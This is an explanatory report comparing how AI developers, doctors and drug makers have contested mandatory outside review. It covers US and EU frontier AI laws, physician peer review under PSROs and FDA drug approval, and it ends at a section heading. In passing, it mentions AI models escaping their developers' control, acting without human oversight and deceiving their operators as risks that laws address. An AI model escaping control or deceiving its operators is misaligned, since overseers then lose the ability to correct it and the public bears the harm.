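# How industries contest mandatory outside review of AI systems before release

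## What is mandatory outside review, and how much of it do AI developers face?

Mandatory outside review is a legally required assessment of a product or service by someone other than its maker. Many industries face it in some form. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner design. Governments are now considering whether to require similar review of the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models, before release. The companies that build these models contest how much review should be required.

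US lawmakers have focused on large, rare harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety law. The law covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Under the statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

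### From self-assessment to licence

In the weakest form of review, the developer assesses its own model. Its staff test whether the model can, for example, help someone break into a power company's network, and its managers decide whether to release it. The developer can also publish a safety framework that states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A law can then penalize the company for breaking these commitments, but the developer still picks the thresholds. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill prescribes no particular standard and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Strictly speaking, neither arrangement is outside review, but most US law on frontier models requires nothing more.

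In a third-party audit, an independent organisation reviews the developer, and the strictness of that review depends heavily on what the auditor has to decide. Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 will check whether a company complied with its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explained in *Show Your Work* (2026). They can therefore pass a company with a lax framework if the company followed it. The pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives would add a stricter check for the biggest developers, on whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

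Government testing of AI models is already routine, but it is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under these agreements, officials learn what a model can do, but the company decides whether to release it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to make such reviews mandatory and have the Energy Department run them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

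Under a licensing regime, a developer must wait for an official's approval before releasing a model, whereas every weaker arrangement lets it release the model unless somebody stops it. Licensing was once a respectable position in the industry, and CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful frontier models in 2023. Some rules fall just short of licensing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks. Developers would not have needed a permit, so they would have made the first judgement about their own models. The final law omitted the ban.

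### Licensing whom, or what?

The word "licensing" confuses these disputes because it can apply to the firm, the product or the inspector. In medicine, the first two are clearly separate because a state licenses the doctor and a federal agency approves the drug. In AI, the arguments for and against each kind of licensing differ considerably, and people often respond to one kind when their opponent is proposing another.

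Licensing a developer means deciding whether it may build frontier models at all. The FRONTIER Act's requirement is closer to registration. A large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, or it would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and no official would judge whether the firm is competent or careful.

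Under a licensing system, each model would need approval before release, as new drugs do. None of the main US or EU rules in force requires this for frontier models, and neither does the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would require private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations, to get a licence from the Commerce Department. The department would examine their methods and their independence from the AI industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, presents this as an alternative to writing detailed technical standards into law. An objection to officials deciding which models the public may use carries little weight against the licensing of auditors, but more against a separate clause that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

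### The rules in December 2026

The table shows how much mandatory outside review a developer faces if it sells in the United States and the European Union. Compute thresholds are limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training; 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What must happen before release | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a transparency report before or at release; large developers also need a safety framework and must summarise their risk assessments | No one; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
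| New York RAISE Act (starts 1 January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; disclose any use of outside evaluators | No one; financial penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 (starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028) | Large frontier developers, on nearly the same definition as California's | Publish a safety framework; the independent audit is yearly and not tied to a release | No one; financial penalties |
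| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers of models that meet federal agencies' benchmarks, if they volunteer | Nothing compulsory; they may submit a model up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners" | No one |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (in force) | Basic duties from 10^23 operations; safety duties from 10^25 or by designation | Evaluate the model, internally or externally; assess and reduce risks; secure it | No prior approval; the European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
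| FRONTIER Act (pending; as introduced 23 July 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three sizes by revenue and AI spending | Publish a transparency report before or at release; larger firms also face yearly audits, and the largest a continuing assessment by a licensed auditor | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk |

No US law in force requires a frontier developer to let outsiders examine a model before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer can lawfully report that none were. Developers may also publish the transparency report on the same day as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin,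 although a company could commit several violations. The provision that lets the Attorney General sue a company for failing to follow its own framework may be more serious, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty.

New York ended up with nearly the same law as California. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that the differences between the two laws were minor but meaningful and that the convergence mattered more. According to CSIS, New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes definitions and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical.

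Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares the statute to securities regulation because it requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it, without giving the state authority to declare a model good or bad.

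At the federal level, AI developers face only voluntary review. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers who analysed the June order, stress that it relies on voluntary collaboration throughout. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a scheme that developers need not join. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors. The accord is also voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An external audit under such an accord may be good, but the company can stop answering the auditor's questions.

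The federal government can still use trade law to restrict access to particular models, although no review statute sets the terms. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Ten days after the June order, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

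Europe's safety duties start at a lower computing threshold than the American rules. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that three models exceeded 10^26 operations and around fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. The European duties would apply to all of these models, and the American rules to three at most. Europe's rules also cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. But the AI Act is less strict about outside review than its reputation suggests, because it lets developers do the required evaluation themselves. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act does call for third-party evaluators, but it excuses signatories whose model is similar to one already considered safe, or who cannot find qualified experts. Articles 92 and 93 of the Act allow the Commission to evaluate a model and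 ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but they do not require every model to pass a review before release.

The FRONTIER Act would change the American position most, but its terms are not settled. As introduced, it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no new bill text had followed by late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier developers, but thinks divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

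### Who is affected

AI companies have conflicting interests in regulation. The frontier labs carry nearly all the direct duties, but they are not the most hostile to them. They already write safety frameworks, so a law that requires one adds little to their work and also binds their less careful rivals. OpenAI has endorsed the three-state template as the basis for a national standard, MultiState reports, and the NYU Stern Center excluded Anthropic and OpenAI from the "fierce tech lobby" that Illinois legislators faced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said third-party auditing already has support from both large developers and safety advocates.

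Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run or alter them, and they cannot recall a model afterwards. An order to suspend a model after release therefore comes too late to do much, so a check is useful only before release, and a failed check is more serious. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. CSIS counts that requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions. The version that the legislature passed limited it to models and copies under the developer's own control. This spared open-weight developers the impossible task of shutting down copies that other people had downloaded, but it also left those copies outside the shutdown rule.

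Investors have to think about companies that are still small. SB 53 exempts most of them for now, but the legislature also found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written by two people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It objects that the costs of the California and New York proposals fall far outside each state and exceed the local benefits.

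Trade associations represent many technology companies, and the position those members can most easily agree on is support for a single rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claims that replacing state AI laws with federal law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate concerns the effect of having fifty sets of rules, so it does little to show whether one national audit requirement would be worth its cost.

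The frontier laws place no duties on hospitals, employers and others who use AI, and Saxena notes that companies which only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements under the federal proposal. But these users depend on checks they cannot perform. A hospital can measure how well a model summarises its patient notes, but it has no practical way to find out whether the model will deceive its operators. Users would also remain subject to state law, because the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how organisations use AI. Perault and Ramaswamy favour a division of labour that would direct state regulators towards these users and away from developers.

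### Three claims against outside review

Most objections from these groups come down to three claims, all of which older industries made before AI companies did. The quality claim is that outside review makes the product worse or delays its benefits. The libertarian magazine Reason quoted Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute making a version of this claim. He credited the protein-structure system AlphaFold to researchers' freedom to "release and iterate on imperfect models in the open". Barkley was objecting to a bill on legal liability, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to a rule that holds back a model's release.

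The state-power claim is that outside review gives government a power that it will misuse or extend. The claim is strongest against a licence or an emergency order, and fairly weak against a law like California's, under which officials receive documents and can sue over them.

The internal-review claim is that the industry already checks its own work, and does so better than outsiders could. California's legislature accepted part of this claim when it passed SB 53. It found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

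## How did American doctors fight outside review, and what came of it?

American doctors made all three claims in the early 1970s, when Congress created Professional Standards Review Organizations (PSROs) to check the care that federal health programs paid for. Doctors ran these local bodies, so the reviewers were outsiders to the doctor under review but still members of the profession. PSROs could deny government payment for a hospital stay and recommend penalties, but they could not stop anyone from practising.

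### Medicare without supervision

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body for doctors, opposed Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. The AMA failed to stop the program, but opponents of Medicare won a large concession in the 1965 law. Section 1801 denied federal officials "any supervision or control over the practice of medicine". Insurers, mostly Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, processed the bills. The American Hospital Association had helped create Blue Cross and owned its name until 1972, so an insurer with close ties to hospitals was checking their charges.

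Doctors had unusual political strength. The sociologist Eliot Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that autonomy defines a profession, and that professions win it by persuading society to let them regulate themselves. Doctors also had practical advantages, according to *The Changing Focus of Peer Review under Medicare* (Mellette, 1986). Patients could not judge their own treatment, hospitals needed doctors to fill their beds, and insurers usually saw a case weeks after the patient had received care.

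Medicare required internal review, with each hospital having a committee of doctors check whether patients needed to be there. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Material Relating to Professional Standards Review Organizations (PSRO's)* (1974) reprints the Finance Committee's earlier conclusion that this review was "more form than substance". One state medical society had told the Finance Committee that review worked well where beds were scarce and was often token elsewhere.

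Doctors soon found ways to exploit the lack of supervision. In 1967 Cook County Hospital in Chicago reclassified 105 salaried doctors as administrators so they could bill Medicare as volunteers for a separate nonprofit group. The hospital had received just over $3 million by the end of 1968. Senate staff spent a year going through doctors' claims, and the Finance Committee held hearings in 1969. One doctor had billed $58,000 for house calls to 49 patients. Another had claimed 4,560 visits in a year to 54 nursing home residents, or about 84 visits each.

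Robert Ball, the commissioner of Social Security, told senators that his agency had investigated 1,200 suspected frauds. Most turned out to be innocent mistakes, and 14 had gone to the Justice Department. These numbers are weak evidence of how common fraud was, because the insurers were paying most claims without much checking. John Veneman, undersecretary of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), doubted that the profession would do better by itself, saying that too often "'peer review' becomes 'peer justification'".

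### Two plans for peer review

The AMA saw that federal review was coming and drafted its own plan. In May 1970 it took the draft to Senator Wallace Bennett, a Utah Republican whom it had supported in an earlier campaign. Bennett agreed that doctors should judge other doctors, but he thought the plan covered too little and gave the public too few safeguards. He announced a stronger proposal in July.

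| | AMA plan, 1970 | Bennett's proposal, 1970 | Law signed in October 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | State medical societies, through local panels of three doctors | Local doctors' organisations, with priority for medical societies; HEW could choose another body if they refused or did only token work | New nonprofit bodies open to every licensed doctor in the area; no other kind of body eligible before 1976 |
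| What they review | Doctors' services and charges | All care under Medicare and Medicaid, including hospital and nursing home stays, with advance approval of elective admissions | Care under both programs, but not fees; a softer rule on advance approval |
| Penalties | Disciplinary recommendations to HEW | Fines, suspension or exclusion from federal programs, prosecution, steps against the doctor's licence | Suspension or exclusion, or repayment of up to $5,000; no fines as such |

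The difference in scope mattered most for spending. Bennett pointed out that doctors' own services made up a fairly small share of federal health costs. Most of the money went to hospitals and nursing homes, but doctors decided who was admitted and how long they stayed. Under the AMA plan, reviewers could have questioned a surgeon's fee without asking whether the patient needed two weeks in hospital.

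The AMA cared most about who would sit on the panels. In its own account of the law's history, which Bennett quoted in the Senate, it called the rule that a state medical society could not be the reviewing agency a "basic difference". The societies already had great influence over doctors' careers. *The American Medical Association*, a 1954 study in the Yale Law Journal, found that membership could help a doctor get referrals, hospital appointments and specialty ratings, and that most county societies in the South refused to admit Black doctors. The 1972 law let any licensed doctor join a PSRO without belonging to a society or paying it dues, so it avoided giving the societies public authority over non-members.

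The Finance Committee still left the work to doctors because it believed that only they were generally qualified to judge whether another doctor's orders were necessary, and that government was badly equipped to do so. It saw the main risk as that a doctors' organisation might become a "token buffer designed to create an illusion of professional concern", in which case the Secretary of HEW could replace it. In December 1970 the Senate voted 48 to 18 against removing Bennett's amendment, but that year's bill died before the two chambers could agree on a text. Bennett tried again in 1972 and succeeded.

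### The doctors' case

Many doctors thought the law was an attack on their profession. Speakers at the AMA's 1973 annual conference called it unconstitutional and threatened to sue or strike. The association then circulated a dossier called *Deleterious Effects of PSROs*, and Bennett answered its main points in the Senate on 2 April 1974.

The AMA's best-known objection was a form of the quality claim. PSROs would compare each case with "norms", the usual treatments and lengths of stay for patients of that age with that diagnosis. The AMA warned that this would produce "cookbook medicine", in which doctors followed a recipe instead of treating the individual patient. Bennett replied that the law allowed a range of acceptable treatments and that the norms were only checkpoints, so a doctor who wanted to keep a patient longer would have to explain why to another doctor. He also produced a 1972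 resolution in which the AMA had supported norms, on condition that organised medicine developed them. This weakened the AMA's position because it suggested that the real dispute was over who would write the norms.

The objection still had some substance. Mellette cites research by John Wennberg, who found that doctors in different New England communities treated the same conditions very differently, especially conditions that come with age. Nobody knew which treatment was best for many of these conditions, so a norm based on local practice could turn a local habit into a standard. But the research also weakens the doctors' case, since much of the individual judgement they were defending rested on habit too.

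The claim about state power centred on the Secretary of HEW, who would choose the PSROs, could replace them and would impose the penalties. Doctors also feared that officials would read patients' records. Bennett answered that private insurers had been reading them for years, and that the AMA's draft had contained no specific privacy protections. The law made improper disclosure a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison. But it also let the Secretary add further exceptions by regulation, so the doctors had some reason to worry about how a later Secretary would use that power.

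Doctors who made the internal-review claim could point to medical societies in places such as Sacramento and San Joaquin County in California, which had set up their own review foundations. Bennett had modelled parts of his amendment on these foundations. The Senate Finance Committee took their success as proof that peer review could work everywhere, but found that most of the country had nothing similar. The AMA could reply that voluntary review was spreading without a federal law. But by 1972 Medicare had spent seven years requiring hospitals to review themselves, with poor results.

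The AMA also argued that review would cost more than it saved. Bennett said that the early foundations had saved more than they spent, and that ending older forms of review would offset part of the PSROs' costs. Whether review saved money was the only part of the dispute that researchers later measured.

### The decision to cooperate

Doctors disagreed widely about PSROs, as shown by the witness list and subject index of the Senate Finance Committee's *Implementation of PSRO Legislation* (1974), the record of two days of hearings that May. The Council of Medical Staffs, which represented doctors at private hospitals, thought PSROs would ration care. The California Medical Association testified about the opposition of most doctors in the state. Pennsylvania's medical foundation supported the program. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, worried instead that self-regulation involved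 a conflict of interest.

Claude Welch, a Boston surgeon and AMA delegate, made the case for cooperating in the New England Journal of Medicine, days before the AMA was due to decide. He used the fear of state power as an argument for joining. Doctors could steer the PSROs if they took part, he argued, but if they refused, the Secretary of HEW could become a "health czar" with a bureaucracy behind him. He also thought that Congress had already given doctors "enormous amounts of power", and that the dossier had hardened opinion in Congress against the AMA.

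The law supported his reasoning. Until January 1976 the Secretary could choose only doctors' organisations, but after that he could turn to medical schools, health departments or insurers if no suitable group of doctors had come forward, so a boycott would have put the profession's role in review at risk. By 1 May 1974 doctors' groups had submitted 131 proposals to plan, run or support PSROs. In June the AMA's House of Delegates chose to cooperate, while a smaller group, the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, challenged the law's constitutionality in court.

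### How the review worked

HEW first divided the country into 195 areas, later 203. *The Impact of PSROs on Health-Care Costs* (Koretz, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), described the usual routine. Within about a day of a patient's admission, a coordinator, often a nurse, checked that the patient needed to be in hospital and set a date for the next check. The coordinator passed doubtful cases to a doctor, because only a doctor could turn a case down. If the doctor did so, Medicare or Medicaid stopped paying after a short grace period. The patient's own doctor could still keep the patient in hospital, but someone else would have to pay. Patients, doctors and hospitals could all appeal.

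PSROs could write their own standards, but most used criteria published by the AMA, together with regional figures on how long patients usually stayed. Many of the standards therefore came from the same profession that had warned of cookbook medicine. Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 will likewise apply each AI company's own framework.

The law also required PSROs to delegate review to any hospital that could do it, and by June 1979 about 78 percent of the hospitals under review were reviewing themselves. *The Effect of PSROs on Health Care Costs* (Ginsburg and Koretz, 1979), an earlier CBO study, put the median cost per review at $8.76 when hospitals did it and $10.94 when PSRO staff did. But delegation also let hospitals with empty beds decide whether their own patients should leave.

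The program grew slowly. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Implementation of the Professional Standards Review Organization Program* (1977) that 37 areas still had no PSRO in April 1977, including all of Texas, Georgia and Nebraska. In Texas, the state medical association had won a lawsuit over how HEW drew the areas. By mid-1978, reviewers were at work in 118 of the 203 areas.

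Money then became the main constraint on PSROs. Their funding rose only from $147 million in 1978 to $155 million in 1980, a cut after inflation, while they were expanding into many more hospitals. Most could no longer afford to review every patient and began reviewing only selected cases. Koretz reported that fewer than half of the Medicare and Medicaid patients in hospitals under PSRO review were being reviewed, and nobody had firm figures on how PSROs chose which cases to review.

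For years, PSROs had little ability to use the strongest penalties. HEW did not issue the rules for using the PSRO law's own penalties until February 1980, more than seven years after the law passed. Before then, PSROs could recommend excluding a doctor only under an older, narrower provision, and their usual sanction was to refuse payment.

### What it cost and saved

CBO evaluated the program twice by comparing areas that had started review with areas that had not. Using 1977 data, Ginsburg and Koretz estimated that PSROs had reduced the days Medicare patients spent in hospital by about 2 percent. Koretz's estimate from 1978 data was 1.5 percent. The lower figure came from better methods and did not mean that the PSROs had got worse, but they had not improved with experience either.

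Even this small effect is uncertain. Doctors in each area had decided whether to take part, so the areas with and without PSROs may have differed in ways the analysts could not correct for. Koretz calculated that chance alone would produce an apparent effect of that size in about one analysis in ten. In the South, review seemed to increase hospital use, which he found hard to explain.

Another dispute concerned how to convert hospital days into money. When a patient leaves a day early, the hospital saves on meals, supplies and some staff time, but it still has to pay for the building and most of its employees. CBO assumed that about 60 percent of a hospital's costs were fixed in this way. If Medicare patients used fewer days, Medicare's payment formula moved part of the fixed cost to private patients through higher charges. That part of the federal government's savings was not a saving for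 the country as a whole.

This helps explain why two official evaluations of the same year disagreed. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran the program, found that PSROs had saved $50.5 million in 1977 at a cost of $45.9 million, or $1.10 for every dollar spent. Ginsburg and Koretz objected that the agency had counted costs shifted to private patients as savings. After correcting this and making several other changes, some in the program's favour, they estimated savings of 70 cents for every dollar spent.

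In a later study, Koretz counted savings both to society and to the federal government. He compared each with the full cost of PSRO review and with its extra cost over the hospital review it had replaced.

| Savings counted | Per dollar of the full cost | Per dollar of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resources saved by society as a whole | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Medicare payments saved by the federal government | $0.90 | $1.20 |

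The most favourable figure, $1.20, meant a net saving of about $18 million in 1980, less than 0.1 percent of Medicare's spending on hospital insurance. The PSROs' own claims about their performance were unreliable. When GAO recalculated the savings reported by seven PSROs, it found wide discrepancies and often incomplete data. Bennett's case for the program had relied partly on similar local results.

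### Replacement

By 1981 Congress was considering whether to end the PSRO program. The Senate Finance Committee's *Proposed Phaseout of PSROs and Utilization Review Requirements* (1981) lists Joseph Boyle as the AMA's witness. He had spoken for the California Medical Association at the 1974 hearings. GAO's *Proposal To Phase Out Professional Standards Review Program* (1981) noted that Congress had acted because the review mechanisms of the time were inadequate. Abolishing PSROs would leave that problem unsolved.

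In 1982 Congress replaced them with Peer Review Organizations, which kept the basic idea of medical review. A change in how Medicare paid hospitals probably mattered more. Hospitals had recovered their costs for each day of care, so a longer stay brought in more money. The 1982 law started a shift to a fixed price for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis, which gave hospitals a reason to send patients home early without a reviewer telling them to. Mellette expected new conflicts between cost and quality, since the danger was now that patients would receive too little care.

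The AMA came to accept federal peer review, largely on its own terms. Lonnie Bristow set out its position in *More Professionalism, Less Regulation* (1991). He wrote that the doctors under review should develop and agree on the general policies for review, and that reviewers should emphasise education over sanctions. He also thought the new organisations generally judged the need for care better than Medicare's insurers did.

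### Were the doctors right?

The AMA was arguably right about cost. Both of CBO's measures of savings support its position when compared with the full cost of review. But Bennett had also said that ending older forms of review would offset part of the expense. With that offset included, the federal government came out slightly ahead, while society still lost 20 cents on the dollar. The AMA's warning was closer to the truth than Bennett's confident view, though by less than the 40-cent figure suggests.

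This does little to support the doctors' other claims. Neither CBO study measured the quality of care, and Koretz noted that nobody had collected representative data on the health of patients whose stays PSROs had shortened, so the doctors' fear of cookbook medicine remained untested. The health czar they had warned of did not appear. HEW was slow to use its powers, and no organisation outside the medical profession ever applied to run a PSRO.

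The other explanation is that the program failed because Congress had put doctors in charge of reviewing themselves. Ginsburg and Koretz quoted observers who compared this to "placing the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". Doctors and hospitals earned more when patients stayed longer, so strict review would have cost their profession money. Personal ties also made strict review harder. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* (2022) notes that peer reviewers may have to judge friends, classmates and the colleagues who send them patients. At an HEW conference in 1975, Freidson argued that doctors learn to treat disagreements about care as differences of opinion, so they are reluctant to call a colleague's decision an error. He also expected them to adapt their paperwork to whatever standards the PSROs set.

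The best evidence for this reading is a seasonal pattern in the 1977 data. PSROs reduced hospital use in the first half of the year, when hospitals were busier, and had very little effect in the second half. Doctors gain from strict review when beds are short, because it makes room for their next patients, but hospitals want to fill empty beds. The pattern matches what the state medical society had told the Senate about hospital committees years earlier, which suggests that the new system kept a weakness of the old one.

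Doctors' control does not fully explain why review cut hospital days by only 2 percent. Ginsburg and Koretz cited research suggesting that about 11 percent of hospital days were inappropriate. In one closely studied hospital, doctors were responsible for only 42 percent of those days. Another 42 percent came from problems in the health system, mainly a shortage of nursing home beds. If that hospital was typical, doctors' decisions accounted for between 4 and 5 percent of all days, so a 2 percent cut was a respectable share of what reviewers could hope to change. The study covered only 218 patients, so this is a rough guide at best. Hospitals also tended to refill about 40 percent of the beds that review had emptied.

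There was also little sign that a more independent reviewer would have done better. The agency that ran the program found no difference between hospitals that reviewed themselves and those that PSRO staff reviewed, although CBO considered the comparison inconclusive. Insurers had done poorly when Medicare relied on them to question doctors' bills. Congress never tested a body with medical expertise and no stake in the result. Doctors' self-interest seems the most likely reason that review weakened when beds were empty, but the poor financial return was also partly due to hospitals' fixed costs, which no reviewer could have removed.

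## Would outside review make the product worse or later?

Nobody measured whether PSROs led to the "cookbook medicine" doctors had warned of. Drug review is a better test of the claim that outside review lowers quality, because economists and pharmacologists have spent about fifty years estimating how much it harms patients.

Critics of drug review argue that regulators have good reason to delay approvals. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families can testify. If it holds back a good one, people die of the disease they already had, and nobody blames the delay. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the debate, quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying that he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were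 too frequent to count.

The critics also object to an agency making one decision for everybody. A drug that is too dangerous for most patients may suit a few, and a good doctor may know which ones. The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna wanted doctors to weigh risk against benefit for each patient, instead of an agency doing it for the whole society. Slow review can also push people towards treatments that nobody has checked. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that patients make heavy use of treatments outside the FDA's jurisdiction before an approved one arrives, and that some of these may be unsafe or useless.

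### What the 1962 law added

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used this law to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market because the company had not tested it properly. Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the drug caused severe defects in at least 10,000 children worldwide.

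The old law, however, let companies hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision, and some 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. Ten babies whose mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy were born with deformities.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove through controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over human trials, and a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had missed its deadline. Seidman illustrates the extra work with page counts from the drug maker Parke-Davis, which submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

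The safety review that stopped thalidomide existed before these additions. Most of the debate about lost drugs concerns the additions, especially the requirement to prove that a drug works. This limits what the drug evidence can show about AI, since none of the main frontier AI rules would make a developer prove that its model is useful. The FDA's control over testing and its freedom to take as long as it liked are closer to what AI companies fear.

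### Counting the missing drugs

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) gives the best-known estimate of the damage. It counts new chemical entities, or drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

The number of new drugs might have fallen without the law, so Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions before 1962. It used the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

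Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors who had believed exaggerated claims would learn from experience, so sales of bad drugs would drop within a few years. He compared sales one year and four years after launch and found little decline. He calculated from this that doctors and patients had wasted about $0.4 million on a typical year's new drugs in their first year on sale, compared with benefits of $43 million. He put the net loss from the amendments at $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly the effect of a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

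The weak point in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors learn which drugs work. Many patients get better whatever they take, so a doctor who sees a few dozen of them cannot tell a useless drug from a modestly good one. Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman on this at hearings in 1973, citing a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought it should rarely be used.

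Peltzman anticipated the objection and looked at what better-informed buyers did. California and Illinois, for example, kept lists of the drugs they would pay for under public assistance. If the amendments had filtered out bad drugs, newer drugs should have appeared on these lists more often than older ones. In Illinois there was no significant difference, and in California the older drugs appeared more often.

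Peltzman concluded that ineffective drugs had been either a trivial problem or one that the FDA could do little about. Later evidence casts doubt on both claims. The National Academy of Sciences was already reviewing drugs approved before 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had used that review to judge 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The count includes combinations and copies as well as new chemicals, so it does not directly refute his calculation, but nearly a third of the products is a lot of waste for his method to have missed.

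Five years after Peltzman's article, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised a different objection, that Peltzman had blamed regulation for everything his model could not explain. Drug companies might have used up the easier discoveries, and better methods of detecting toxicity had made testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought this fear alone would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

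Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain to separate these causes. British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had hit Britain harder, but until 1971 British law did not require proof that a drug worked.

| New drugs discovered and introduced per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | About sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | About threefold |

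From this comparison and several statistical models, they estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. The estimate is deliberately cautious. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British firms developed many drugs with American rules in mind, so some of the British decline was probably due to regulation too. But the productivity of American research was already falling by roughly 10 percent a year in the late 1950s, before the new law.

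The critics were right that the 1962 law delayed new drugs and reduced their number. Peltzman's figure for the loss is probably too high, because regulation caused only part of the decline in new drugs and because he found so little waste for the law to prevent.

### The drugs that Britain had

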